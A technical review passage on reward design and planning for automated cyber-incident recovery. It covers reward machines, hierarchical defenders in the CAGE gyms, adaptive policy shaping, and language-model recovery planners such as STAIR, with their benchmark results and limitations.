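The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to p₁ + p₂ + n₁ + n₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable policies. Therefore, no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the state at server 2 includes the defender's action at server 1, because the reward for patching server 2 can then depend on that action.

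This limitation often matters little in practice. A designer who does not mind which server the defender patches can reward patching server 1, which a Markov reward can express. But the problem also arises outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In almost every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of these sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed widely from one another.

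They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment, which makes it impractical for a network with 10³⁹ states. They further show that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for gyms that draw a new network for every episode, as CAGE 4 does.

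### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, add memory in a compact form. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. It has a finite set of states, a starting state and usually some final states. A labelling function L examines each step and lists which events from a fixed vocabulary have just occurred. In the simpler version, the machine then computes its next state u′ and the reward r from its current state u and those events:

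u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and r = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

The reward now depends on history, but only through u. If the agent receives u along with the state of the environment, the problem is an ordinary MDP again and standard algorithms apply.

The next table is an invented machine for one infected server. The defender loses 1 point per step until the service is running again.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
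|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Nothing done | Defender contains the attack | 1 | −1 |
| 1. Attack contained | Defender copies the disk | 2 | −1 |
| 1. Attack contained | Defender wipes the disk without a copy | 3 | −21 |
| 2. Evidence preserved | Defender evicts the attacker | 3 | −1 |
| 3. Attacker evicted | Defender restores the service | End | −1 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | Attacker returns | 0 | −1 |
| Any | Anything else | No change | −1 |

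Completing the four stages in order scores −4, and skipping the copy scores −23. Recovery can still finish without the evidence, so losing it carries an extra penalty of 20. That penalty has to exceed what the defender saves by skipping the copy, which is one point here but was 120 points in the earlier example with a two-hour copy. If the attacker returns just after the eviction, the defender has to start again and scores −8. The defender cannot gain by letting the attacker back in, because no event earns a bonus.

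Toro Icarte and colleagues use the machine's structure to speed up learning. Because the labelling function identifies which events occurred, the algorithm can calculate the reward the same step would have produced from every other machine state and train on all the results. With the machine above, each real step gives four training examples. A defender that copies the disk before containment wastes a step, but the algorithm still learns the value of copying it afterwards. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this method still converges to the best policy.

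They can also calculate a value for each machine state and build a potential for reward shaping from it. But the calculation treats every event as one step away, so a two-hour copy counts the same as a one-minute traffic block.

A third method trains a separate policy for each move between machine states. It can learn quickly but may settle on a worse plan, because each policy learns to finish its own stage as soon as possible. For example, switching off an infected server might be the quickest way to contain an attack, but it would erase the evidence in the server's memory.

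### How many states a recovery machine needs

If the six stages of recovery always follow the same order, a machine needs seven states, one for each number of completed stages from 0 to 6. If the stages can be completed in any order, it needs an independent flag for each stage, which gives 2⁶ = 64 states. If the only rule is that preservation comes before eviction, 48 of the 64 remain, and all three counts are small for a computer.

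Separate flags for every host in CAGE 2 would require 78 flags, which have far too many combinations for a method that computes a training example for each machine state. Reward machines also cannot count without limit, so a penalty that rises each time the attacker returns would eventually have to stop rising.

### When stage detection is wrong

In a simulator, the labelling function can read the true state of the network. On a real network it must rely on monitoring tools, and its mistakes persist. If it wrongly reports an eviction, the machine above moves to state 3 while the attacker is still inside. The defender then restores the service, and the episode ends as a success. If it misses a real eviction, the defender repeats work. If each of the six stages is detected correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of detecting all six correctly is 0.95⁶, or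 about 74 per cent.

One safeguard is to keep a probability for each state of the reward machine, like the belief state of a POMDP. Suppose an attempt to remove the attacker works 70 per cent of the time, and a scan reports "clean" for 95 per cent of clean servers and 10 per cent of infected ones. After one clean scan, the probability that the attacker has gone is 0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.96. A second, independent clean scan raises it to about 0.995. The designer could set a minimum probability that must be reached before the defender reconnects the server. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses the related problem of learning the reward machine itself from unreliable labels.

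Parts of this approach already exist in cyber defence. CAGE 4's mission phases work like a reward machine whose state changes with time instead of the defender's progress. DeepStage comes closer because its reward weights change with the attacker's stage. But neither design records which stages of recovery the defender has completed. Toro Icarte and colleagues developed their methods in settings such as a simulated office, where the agent can detect every relevant event, so their results are weak evidence about networks where an intruder is hiding.

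### Separate policies for investigation and recovery

Singh and colleagues divide the work in the policy instead of the reward. Each of their five CAGE 4 defenders has a master policy that chooses a type of task, and a sub-policy for that task chooses the action and the target. The "investigate" sub-policy can analyse a host or place a decoy. The "recover" sub-policy can remove malicious processes or restore a host, and its observations include only hosts with clear signs of compromise.

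The defenders also need memory, because CAGE 4 reports each alert only once. Singh and colleagues keep each alert in the observation until a recovery action has dealt with it, which improved the reward for a single-policy agent by 12 per cent. Adding records of malicious files improved it by a further 42 per cent, and adding records of attackers touching decoys improved it by another 11 per cent.

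They compared four designs, all trained with PPO:

- H-MARL Expert uses a fixed rule as its master policy. It recovers if there are signs of compromise on a host, and otherwise investigates.
- H-MARL Meta learns its master policy, using sub-policies already trained under the fixed rule.
- H-MARL Collective learns the master policy and the sub-policies together from scratch.
- MARL Decentralized has no hierarchy, only one policy per defender.

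Each result below is an average over 100 episodes against the standard attacker. A false recovery is one performed on a clean machine, and precision is the share of recoveries performed on infected machines.

| | Expert | Meta | Collective | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hosts free of the attacker | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Average steps a host stayed compromised | 44.8 | 62.6 | 35.5 | 56.1 |
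| Useful recoveries | 6.07 | 5.79 | 3.41 | 10.45 |
| False recoveries | 2.20 | 3.74 | 5.79 | 27.99 |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Disruptions of the critical service | 0.88 | 1.14 | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| Reward | −129.5 | −181.6 | −255.6 | −180.0 |

The recovery counts may be averages per defender. Rice and colleagues' figures imply nearly 40 restores per episode for H-MARL Expert, about five times the total here.

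The reward does not reflect large differences in behaviour. H-MARL Meta and the single policy earned almost the same reward, although the single policy made more than seven times as many false recoveries. H-MARL Collective kept the most hosts clean and cleaned them fastest, yet it had the lowest reward and the most disruptions.

The fixed rule was clearly the best design in this test. It also came first against three other attackers, one stealthier, one more aggressive and one focused on the critical service. Its 50-point lead over the single policy is about five times the standard error from random variation between episodes, though that error does not include chance differences between training runs. The learned master policy earned no more reward than the single policy. Singh and colleagues report that it trained three to five times faster, but this excludes the time spent training its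 sub-policies.

The rule worked less well when Singh and colleagues added a third sub-policy for blocking traffic. Blocking may stop the attacker, but it also cuts off legitimate users, so there was no simple rule for when to do it. They tried a rule that used the new sub-policy a quarter of the time when no host showed signs of compromise. Training with this rule became unstable, while the learned master remained stable. When they removed the penalty for cutting off users, the rule did well again and the defenders blocked traffic four times as often.

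This hierarchy separates finding an intrusion from cleaning it up but does not cover the rest of recovery. The "recover" sub-policy can wipe a host at the first sign of compromise, and CAGE 4 has no action for saving the evidence first.

### When one number has to hold several aims

Blocking traffic is hard to judge because it helps security but harms availability. Designers usually weight the score for each aim and add the results, but this can miss a compromise they would prefer. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for security and availability. Whatever the weights, one of the first two policies has a weighted average of at least 5, so training never favours the balanced policy, which always averages 4. Choosing between the first two by coin toss would average (5, 5), but each incident would still score 0 on one aim.

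A final reward equal to the lower of the two scores would favour the balanced policy. Computing it would require a record of both scores over the episode, so the reward would again depend on history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a reward without such a record can express tasks with several objectives.

Priorities may also change during an attack, after training has fixed the weights. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) tested a way to adjust a trained defender without retraining it. They used Cadet and colleagues' version of CAGE 2, which has three critical servers: authentication, database and web. Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers, integrity on the authentication and web servers, and availability on all three. They deliberately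 left these servers out of the CAGE reward, so training did not reward the defender for protecting them.

Their method mixes the action probabilities of two policies:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o)

Here o is the observation, π_RL is the PPO policy trained on the CAGE reward, and π_align is a policy that favours actions that protect the chosen aim. If π_RL gives restoring the database server a probability of 0.1 and π_align gives it 0.7, then with α = 0.5 the combined probability is 0.4. The adaptive version sets α to 1 when the defender observes that the attacker is disrupting a relevant server, and to 0 otherwise. For comparison, they also retrained agents with a bonus for protecting the chosen aim.

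These results are for confidentiality in a network of 16 hosts, against an attacker that targets the critical servers. The alignment score is the share of steps in which the defender chose an action that served the aim. The resilience drop is Cadet and colleagues' measure of harm to all three aims, here with confidentiality weighted at 0.6 and the other two at 0.2 each.

| Defender | Alignment score | CAGE reward | Resilience drop |
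|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors only | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| PPO | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 |
| Fixed mix, α = 0.5 | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 |
| Alignment policy only, α = 1 | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with the larger bonus | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 |

PPO protected the critical servers no better than a defender that took no action. The alignment policy halved the harm but lost more reward than doing nothing. It reduced the harm only slightly more than the adaptive defender did, although its alignment score was almost twice as high. The alignment score counts the defender's choices, so it is a poor guide to their effects.

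Against this attacker, the adaptive defender was barely better than the fixed mix. It reacts only after the attacker has disrupted a server, which leaves the server unprotected for at least one step. Its advantage was clearer when the attacker ignored the critical servers. Its reward was then −731, almost the same as PPO's −729, while the fixed mix got −804. Against an attacker that directly targeted the servers that confidentiality depends on, it beat the fixed mix on both reward and resilience.

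Retraining gave the best balance in the small network, which is evidence against the view that one number cannot represent competing aims. But it requires a new agent whenever priorities change, and Mujtaba and colleagues found that it broke down in larger networks. With 46 hosts, the retrained agents' alignment score fell to 0.06 for availability but only to 0.55 for confidentiality. For confidentiality, the retrained agents had almost the same harm as the adaptive defender (0.32 against 0.31) and a slightly better reward.

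The trade-off can be severe for availability. In the 46-host network, the adaptive defender reduced the resilience drop from PPO's 0.59 to 0.08, but the reward fell from about −2,100 to −11,200. Part of this conflict comes from the experiment's design, because the reward gave no credit for protecting the three servers. The lower reward reflects how protecting them affected the rest of the network, and an operator would have to decide whether that effect was acceptable.

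### Whose order is it?

All these structures build in the designer's view of how to respond. The reward machine above gives no credit for a disk copied before containment, even if copying first would save evidence about to disappear. Singh and colleagues' rule cleans a host immediately, even when watching the attacker for longer might reveal other infected machines. An agent trained with such a structure may never discover a better order. Sutton and Barto's advice about goals is meant to avoid this risk.

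A designer can reduce this risk by fixing the order of stages only where the facts require it. Nobody can recover evidence from a properly wiped disk, so the defender has to preserve evidence before eviction, but can often copy a disk before or after containing the attack. In an example machine from Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent has to bring coffee and mail to an office and can collect them in either order. A recovery machine could likewise allow containment and preservation in either order.

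An agent can also learn the order. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it can learn a reward machine from data or demonstrations. But more freedom does not always lead to a better defence. In the CAGE 4 results, the fixed rule beat the learned master when the right response was fairly obvious, and did worse when blocking traffic made the choice difficult.

Designers still have influence when they leave out explicit stages. CAGE 2's 1-point penalty for restoring a machine favours restoring servers over user hosts, although nobody wrote that order down as a rule. People can find, question and change an order more easily when it is written into a reward machine.

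## Planners that estimate the time left to recover

A reward machine uses its record of completed stages to calculate a reward. A planner can use the same kind of record to estimate how long the rest of the recovery will take, then choose the action that leaves the shortest estimated recovery time, so the reward no longer has to show progress. Recent planners get these estimates from a language model that already has general security knowledge, so they don't need a simulator or thousands of practice episodes. Their success depends on how accurate the estimates are.

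### Recovery as a shortest-path problem

Hammar and colleagues treat recovery as a stochastic shortest-path problem. A path is a series of actions that move the system from one recovery state to another until all six stages are complete. The problem is stochastic because an action may fail. The aim is to complete recovery in the shortest expected time.

In the simplest version, every action takes one unit of time. For a given way of choosing actions, the recovery time-to-go J(s) is then

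J(s) = 1 + Σ P(s′ | s) J(s′)

P(s′ | s) is the probability that the next action leads from state s to state s′, and J is 0 once all stages are complete. The 1 is the time the action takes. It is the same whether the response has just begun or only one action remains, so as a reward it would be the coarse penalty of 1 per step described earlier. Only the second term, the expected time left after the action, reflects progress.

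In this invented example, the stages follow a fixed order and a failed attempt changes nothing.

| Next stage | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Cost of an attempt | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 100% | 1 | 8.75 |
| Assessment | 50% | 1 | 7.75 |
| Preservation | 100% | 1 | 5.75 |
| Eviction | 40% | 1 | 4.75 |
| Hardening | 80% | 1 | 2.25 |
| Restoration | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |

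The defender needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average to evict the attacker, so eviction brings full recovery 2.5 units closer, while copying the evidence brings it only 1 unit closer. A bonus of one point per stage would reward both equally. The time-to-go weights each stage by the work it takes, so the designer does not have to choose the weights.

The planner does not weight stages by urgency. If the order of the stages did not affect their chances of success, the total would be 8.75 whichever stage came first. Early containment shortens the recovery only if delay makes the later stages harder, and the planner's model has to include that effect.

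With only 64 recovery states, a computer could solve the problem almost instantly if it had the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The hard part is predicting how a particular action, such as blocking one address on one firewall, will change a particular network's recovery state. Hammar and colleagues use a language model for these predictions.

### How the planner chooses an action

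The planner uses a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers); the full model has 671 billion. Hammar and colleagues fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on examples of the task. They attacked a testbed of 64 hosts and turned the resulting logs into 500 examples, then used two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI o3, to expand the set to 68,000. In some examples, the model must choose the next action in an incident, and in others it must identify which stages of recovery are complete.

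On 500 incidents kept out of training, fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning together raised the share of actions that matched the reference answer from 16 to 89 per cent. The model's score for identifying the right type of action, such as containment, was already 0.93 out of 1 before fine-tuning and rose only to 0.97. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the main benefit was learning the style of the reference answers.

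Before planning, the system takes details such as vulnerability identifiers from the logs and looks them up in outside databases. A model trained on data up to 2020 might isolate the host in response to a vulnerability discovered in 2021, but with the retrieved information it can suggest measures specific to that vulnerability.

The planner then repeats these steps:

1. The model proposes three candidate actions for the current recovery state.
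2. For each candidate, it predicts the recovery state that would follow.
3. From that state, it continues to propose actions and predict their results until it predicts that all six stages are complete. It simulates three such recoveries for each candidate.
4. The planner averages the lengths of the three recoveries and selects the candidate with the shortest average.
5. The model predicts the state after the selected action, and the process starts again from there.

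Suppose the defenders have just contained a ransomware attack, and the planner runs three simulations of the recovery for each possible next action. If the defenders search the network for other infected machines, recovery takes 5 actions in every simulation. If they restart a switch, it takes 6, 6 and 7 actions. The planner selects the search, since the restart adds to the total without completing any stage of the recovery.

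If the estimates were exact, this procedure could not increase the expected recovery time. The best of three candidates leaves, on average, no more time to recover than one drawn at random, and the planner repeats the choice at every step. However, the procedure requires more computation. If every simulated recovery takes the minimum number of steps, choosing the first action of a six-action plan requires 103 model responses, and the whole plan requires 348.

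### Filtering out actions that achieve nothing

In everyday use, a language model hallucinates when it produces something plausible but false. Hammar and colleagues define a hallucinated action by its effect, as one that leaves the expected time-to-go unchanged:

J(s) − E[J(s′)] = 0

If recovery is expected to take four more units of time, restarting an unaffected server is a hallucinated action because it leaves the expected time at four units. A malware scan with a 50% chance of removing one unit of work reduces the expected time to 3.5 units, so it is not hallucinated even if it finds nothing.

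With accurate estimates, the planner would never choose a useless action over a useful one. The useless action takes one unit and leaves J(s), for a total of 1 + J(s). A useful action has a total of at most 1 + J(s) − δ, where δ is the smallest reduction that any useful action achieves. If each estimate can be wrong by up to Δ, the useless action may look better by Δ and the useful one worse by Δ. The order stays right as long as δ is greater than 2Δ. Hammar and colleagues derive a limit on Δ from the model's prediction errors, which gives the condition

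δ > 2 η J_max (Ĵ_max + 1)

Here η is the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as the sum of the differences between predicted and true probabilities. J_max is the longest true time-to-go, and Ĵ_max is the longest predicted time-to-go. The planner will select a useful action if this condition holds, it runs enough simulations, and at least one candidate action is useful.

The condition is strict. Suppose the longest recovery takes six actions, both in reality and in the model's predictions, and every useful action saves one unit. Then η must be below 1/84 (about 0.012). If the true next state is certain, the model must give it a probability above 99.4 per cent for every state and action. Gao and colleagues, whose planner is described below, fine-tuned a model of the same size on examples from the same dataset, and it predicted all six flags correctly in 98 per cent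 of test cases. Accuracy over many cases differs from η, but a model that is wrong one time in fifty is unlikely to satisfy the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so planning may still help when it is not met.

The theory also leaves out actions that cause harm. The proof assumes that every action is either useful or hallucinated, but reconnecting an infected server is neither under the definition, because it increases the time left. The proof also assumes that the time-to-go is always finite, which excludes destroying the only copy of the evidence.

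Planning cannot help if all the candidate actions are useless. If each is useless with probability h, independently of the others, the chance that all N are useless is hᴺ. Researchers can estimate h by checking a sample of L actions. The probability that h exceeds the observed rate by ε or more is at most e^(−2ε²L). For example, if 6 out of 30 sampled actions are useless, h is below about 48 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Three candidates would then all be useless at most about 11 per cent of the time.

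Independence is a strong assumption, since all three candidates come from the same model and the same description of the incident. A single misreading of the logs could make all three wrong. As the number of candidates rose, the measured rate of hallucinated actions fell roughly linearly instead of exponentially. In their 2025 preprint, Hammar and colleagues took this as a sign that their conditions were not fully met, which they attributed to running only three simulations per candidate.

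### Results on recorded incidents

Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on logs from 25 attacks and 5 false alarms, drawn from four public datasets. They compared its plans with reference responses, counting each action as 1 unit of time, or 2 if it included unnecessary steps. They reported failed recoveries separately. The table also includes versions of the planner with one part removed. Their failure rates come from the preprint.

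| Method | Recovery time | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 13.46 | 3.0% |
| Without retrieved information | 14.68 | 4.1% |
| Without planning | 20.87 | 7.8% |
| Without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (full size) | 17.09 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.2% |

The planner's average recovery time was 17 per cent shorter than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three general models. All three came out in the first half of 2025. The paper's headline figure of 22 per cent corresponds to the comparison with o3. Without planning, the small model was slower than all three general models. The general models appear to have generated their plans directly, without lookahead, so the experiment does not show how well they would do with it.

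The planner's advantage also varied between datasets. On one, o3 was slightly faster than the planner (12.71 against 12.78), and on another the full DeepSeek-R1 was almost as fast (14.39 against 14.22). On a third, the planner took 12.41 units, compared with 21.42 for DeepSeek-R1.

Even the full planner seems to have wasted much of its time. Hammar and colleagues report a "percentage of ineffective actions" of 8.40 for their planner and 11.12 for Gemini. For every method and dataset in the main comparison, this figure is about 5 lower than the recovery time. Gao and colleagues say that recoveries in these datasets typically take about five actions, so the column may show units of time lost to ineffective actions rather than a percentage. If so, the planner wasted more than 8 of its 13 units.

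Counting actions is also an imprecise way to measure recovery time. Hammar and colleagues do not limit what a single action can contain, and the first reference action in their ransomware example both unplugs a server and changes a firewall. A model that combines steps like this gets a shorter measured recovery time for the same work.

### Comparison with PPO

Hammar and colleagues also compared the planner with PPO in CAGE 2 and in a simulated network intrusion. The two methods had similar recovery times and failure rates, but the planner took fewer ineffective actions in CAGE 2. PPO needed about 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident, whereas the planner needed none beyond its general fine-tuning.

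That training time is short. The bigger obstacle for PPO is that someone must first build a simulator of the incident, and Hammar and colleagues note that accurate simulators are rarely available. Once trained, however, a PPO policy responds to an attack much faster than the planner does.

The comparison in CAGE 2 may also understate what PPO can do. Hammar and colleagues removed the decoys, which two of the three best competition entries relied on, and the strongest policies for this gym took hours to train. The result therefore supports only the claim that the planner can match a quickly trained policy at cleaning up, not that it can match the gym's best defenders.

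### Revising the model of the attack

The planner above writes its whole plan from predicted states, without checking whether each action worked. In February 2026, Gao and colleagues presented an agent that compares its predictions with what happens. It starts with a guess about the attacker's tactics, such as gaining access and then keeping it. It searches ahead much as the earlier planner does, but predicts security alerts as well as recovery states. After each action, it compares the predicted alerts with the real ones. If they differ greatly, a larger general model, GPT-5.2, suggests other tactics, and the agent plans again.

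Suppose the agent assumes the attacker only wants to encrypt one server, so it predicts no alerts after disconnecting that server. Alerts from a second server would show that the assumption was wrong. Checking predictions against actual alerts gives the agent some protection against its own mistakes that a plan based entirely on predictions lacks.

Gao and colleagues define the time penalty for an action in minutes. Isolating a host might take a few seconds, and a system scan with configuration changes about half an hour. In their tests, they instead count actions, adding the 20-unit penalty described earlier for failed plans and 1 unit for any action that GPT-5.2 judges superfluous. By this measure, the agent recovered up to 23 per cent faster than the general models.

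Removing the step that revises tactics made only a modest difference, much less than removing planning or fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues suggest that five-action recoveries are too short for revision to matter much. The test data may also explain the result, because the logs are recordings of past attacks and their alerts cannot show the effects of the agent's own actions.

The alert predictions are also weaker than the state predictions. For the four most common combinations of attack tactics, they scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.57 for normal activity. A harmless alert could therefore look like evidence that the agent had misunderstood the attack. GPT-5.2 both suggested tactics to the agent and judged which of its actions were superfluous, so a separate judge would make the result more convincing.

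The agent took about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor to produce a five-action plan. The recovery time does not include this delay. Hammar and colleagues warn that ransomware can encrypt systems or spread within a few minutes, so a real team might have to contain the attack before the first plan is ready.

### STAIR and the graph of the incident

Jiang and colleagues designed STAIR, a planner from August 2026, to keep a detailed record of the incident, act on the running system and use the results to decide what to do next. It does not estimate the time left or simulate the rest of the recovery. It shows how much a planner can gain without lookahead by tracking its progress better.

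The record is a graph. Its nodes represent machines, objects such as malicious files, and the defender, and its edges represent attacks and responses. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, an attacker sends a malicious query through a website's search page and reads a database. One edge runs from the attacker's machine to the page, and another from the page to the database. When STAIR blocks the query, it adds edges from the defender to the page and to the new blocking rule.

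At every step, a language model uses the graph to assess which of the six stages are complete. STAIR then works on the earliest incomplete stage, in the usual order from containment to restoration. Each stage has its own agent, with a memory of earlier attempts and a limited set of tools. If a later alert reveals another infected machine, the model can mark containment as incomplete, and STAIR returns to it. Gao and colleagues' instructions do not allow this.

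The graph also keeps track of problems that remain after a partial repair. In one test case, a general-purpose agent deleted a file that the attacker had planted but left open the upload route used to plant it. When Jiang and colleagues replayed the attack, the file came back. STAIR's graph still listed the route as unresolved, so STAIR continued to work on it.

STAIR also has a database of past actions and their effects. For each decision, it retrieves up to three actions that worked in similar situations and up to three that caused harm.

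### Tests on running systems

Jiang and colleagues built STAIR-Bench, a set of 44 incidents in which real services and attacks run in isolated containers. They used 30 incidents to adjust STAIR and fill its database, and kept the other 14 for testing. Twelve of the 14 involve attack types that also appear among the 30, and two involve new ones. They ran each method ten times on every test incident, with a limit of 30 minutes per run.

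The overall score gives 40 per cent of the weight to hidden checks that the system has recovered, 30 per cent to suppressing the attack, and 15 per cent each to actions that execute successfully and to keeping services available. The comparison includes Claude Code, a general-purpose agent from Anthropic, running on three language models. It also includes SecLoop, which trains a language model with rewards for the results of its security measures.

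| Method | Overall score | Recovery | Attack suppressed | Replayed attack blocked | Services kept available | Steps before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIR | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18.57 |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 19.18 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 22.00 |
| Claude Code with Kimi K3 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 17.07 |
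| Hammar and colleagues' planner | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 12.36 |
| SecLoop | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

STAIR was at least as good as every other method on all four parts of the overall score, so its first place does not depend on how those parts are weighted. The two methods that stopped soonest had the worst results. SecLoop stopped after one step and earned 0.15 of its 0.19 points by leaving the services alone.

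STAIR also performed well on harder incidents. Its overall score fell by 4 per cent, from 0.97 on the simplest cases to 0.93 on the most complex, while the score of Hammar and colleagues' planner fell by 35 per cent. There were only three simple cases and five complex ones.

To find out what each part of STAIR contributes, Jiang and colleagues removed the parts one after another.

| Version of STAIR | Overall score | Recovery | Attack suppressed | Services kept available | Steps before stopping |
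|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18.57 |
| Without the database | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 16.60 |
| Without the database and graph | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 10.80 |
| Without the database, graph and stages | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 7.40 |

Ranking these four versions by number of steps alone would reverse their order. The simplest version stopped 60 per cent sooner than the complete one but left much more of the work undone, so recovery time is useful only for comparing plans that finish the recovery.

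Removing the graph reduced attack suppression the most, from 0.93 to 0.53. But STAIR's lead over other methods on this benchmark seems to depend on the database. Without it, STAIR scored 0.83, slightly below Claude Code with the same language model (0.86). Claude Code had no access to the experience from the 30 training cases, so it and STAIR did not start from the same information.

### The result in CAGE 4

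Jiang and colleagues also ran STAIR in CAGE 4, where the attacker and ordinary users stay active throughout. They left out the database, so this test depends on the graph and the stages. They ran each method on the same 50 randomly generated scenarios of 500 steps.

| Defender | Average reward |
|---|---|
| STAIR | −4,313 |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Pro | −6,061 |
| Random actions | −6,776 |
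| No defence | −6,798 |

STAIR lost about 29 per cent fewer points than Claude Code and did better in 42 of the 50 scenarios. This is evidence that the graph and the stages help a language model even without the database.

This result is not evidence that such a planner can replace a trained policy. Jiang and colleagues did not include a trained policy in their comparison, and trained defenders have scored far better in this gym. Singh and colleagues' H-MARL Expert, for example, averaged −129.5 over 100 episodes. The scores are not directly comparable, partly because STAIR could make at most 25 decisions per defender in 500 steps. That limit may account for much of the gap, but it also reflects how slow and expensive a language model is to run compared with a small neural network.

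### When the model is wrong about its progress

In Hammar and colleagues' planner, the same language model proposes an action, predicts its effect and determines when recovery is complete. An optimistic mistake can therefore make a bad action look good. For example, the model might predict that a vague candidate action, "secure all affected systems", will complete three stages at once. The simulated recoveries for that candidate will then be short, so the planner will select it.

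Considering more candidates makes such mistakes more likely. If each candidate has a 5 per cent chance of a very optimistic estimate, at least one will appear in 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent of six-step plans with one candidate per step, and in 1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60 per cent with three. The planner ranks candidates with these optimistic estimates above the others. Averaging three simulations reduces random errors, but not an error that the model makes every time.

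Planning reduced both recovery times and failures in the experiments, which compared written plans with reference answers. By that standard, the planner failed to complete recovery in only 3 per cent of cases, but on STAIR-Bench it scored 0.48 for recovery and blocked the replayed attack less than half the time.

The re-run probably understates the planner's ability. Jiang and colleagues had to use a second language model to translate its written actions for their tools, and 23 per cent of the actions did not execute successfully. The planner also received no feedback, and the 30-minute limit may have cut off some of its slow searches. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often it stopped because it had wrongly marked every stage as complete. Even so, the contrast shows that success on paper may be weak evidence that a system has recovered.

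The result also depends on what a benchmark counts as recovery. In one STAIR run, the planner stopped the attack and blocked its replay but failed a check for whether it had audited the administrators' privileges. A benchmark that tested only the attack would have counted this run as a complete recovery. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the graph can preserve known problems but cannot ensure that the model identifies every requirement.

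### Checking the effects of actions

One option is to measure progress on the system itself. In STAIR-Bench, software runs the same checks before and after each action, testing, for example, whether a malicious process is still running or a service responds. It then labels the action effective, ineffective or high-risk. For example, shutting down a website to stop an attack through its search page is high-risk because it also cuts off legitimate users.

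In these checks, STAIR executed 92 per cent of its actions successfully, but only 34 per cent made verified progress towards recovery. Some of the other actions may have been necessary for investigation.

Jiang and colleagues use the labels to build the database before testing. During an incident, the planner receives the output of its tools but not the results of the checks, and a language model still decides whether each stage is complete. An obvious next step would be to require a successful check, if one exists, before marking a stage as complete.

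Human review is another safeguard. Hammar and colleagues present their planner as support for security staff and consider human oversight necessary for critical decisions. A reviewer could reject a vague action or ask for evidence that the attacker has gone, although this would lengthen recovery.

On a real network, defenders could automate some checks, such as trying a revoked password or testing whether the original attack still works on a patched service. Assessment is much harder to verify, because a check can confirm that a known backdoor is gone but not that the attacker left no others.
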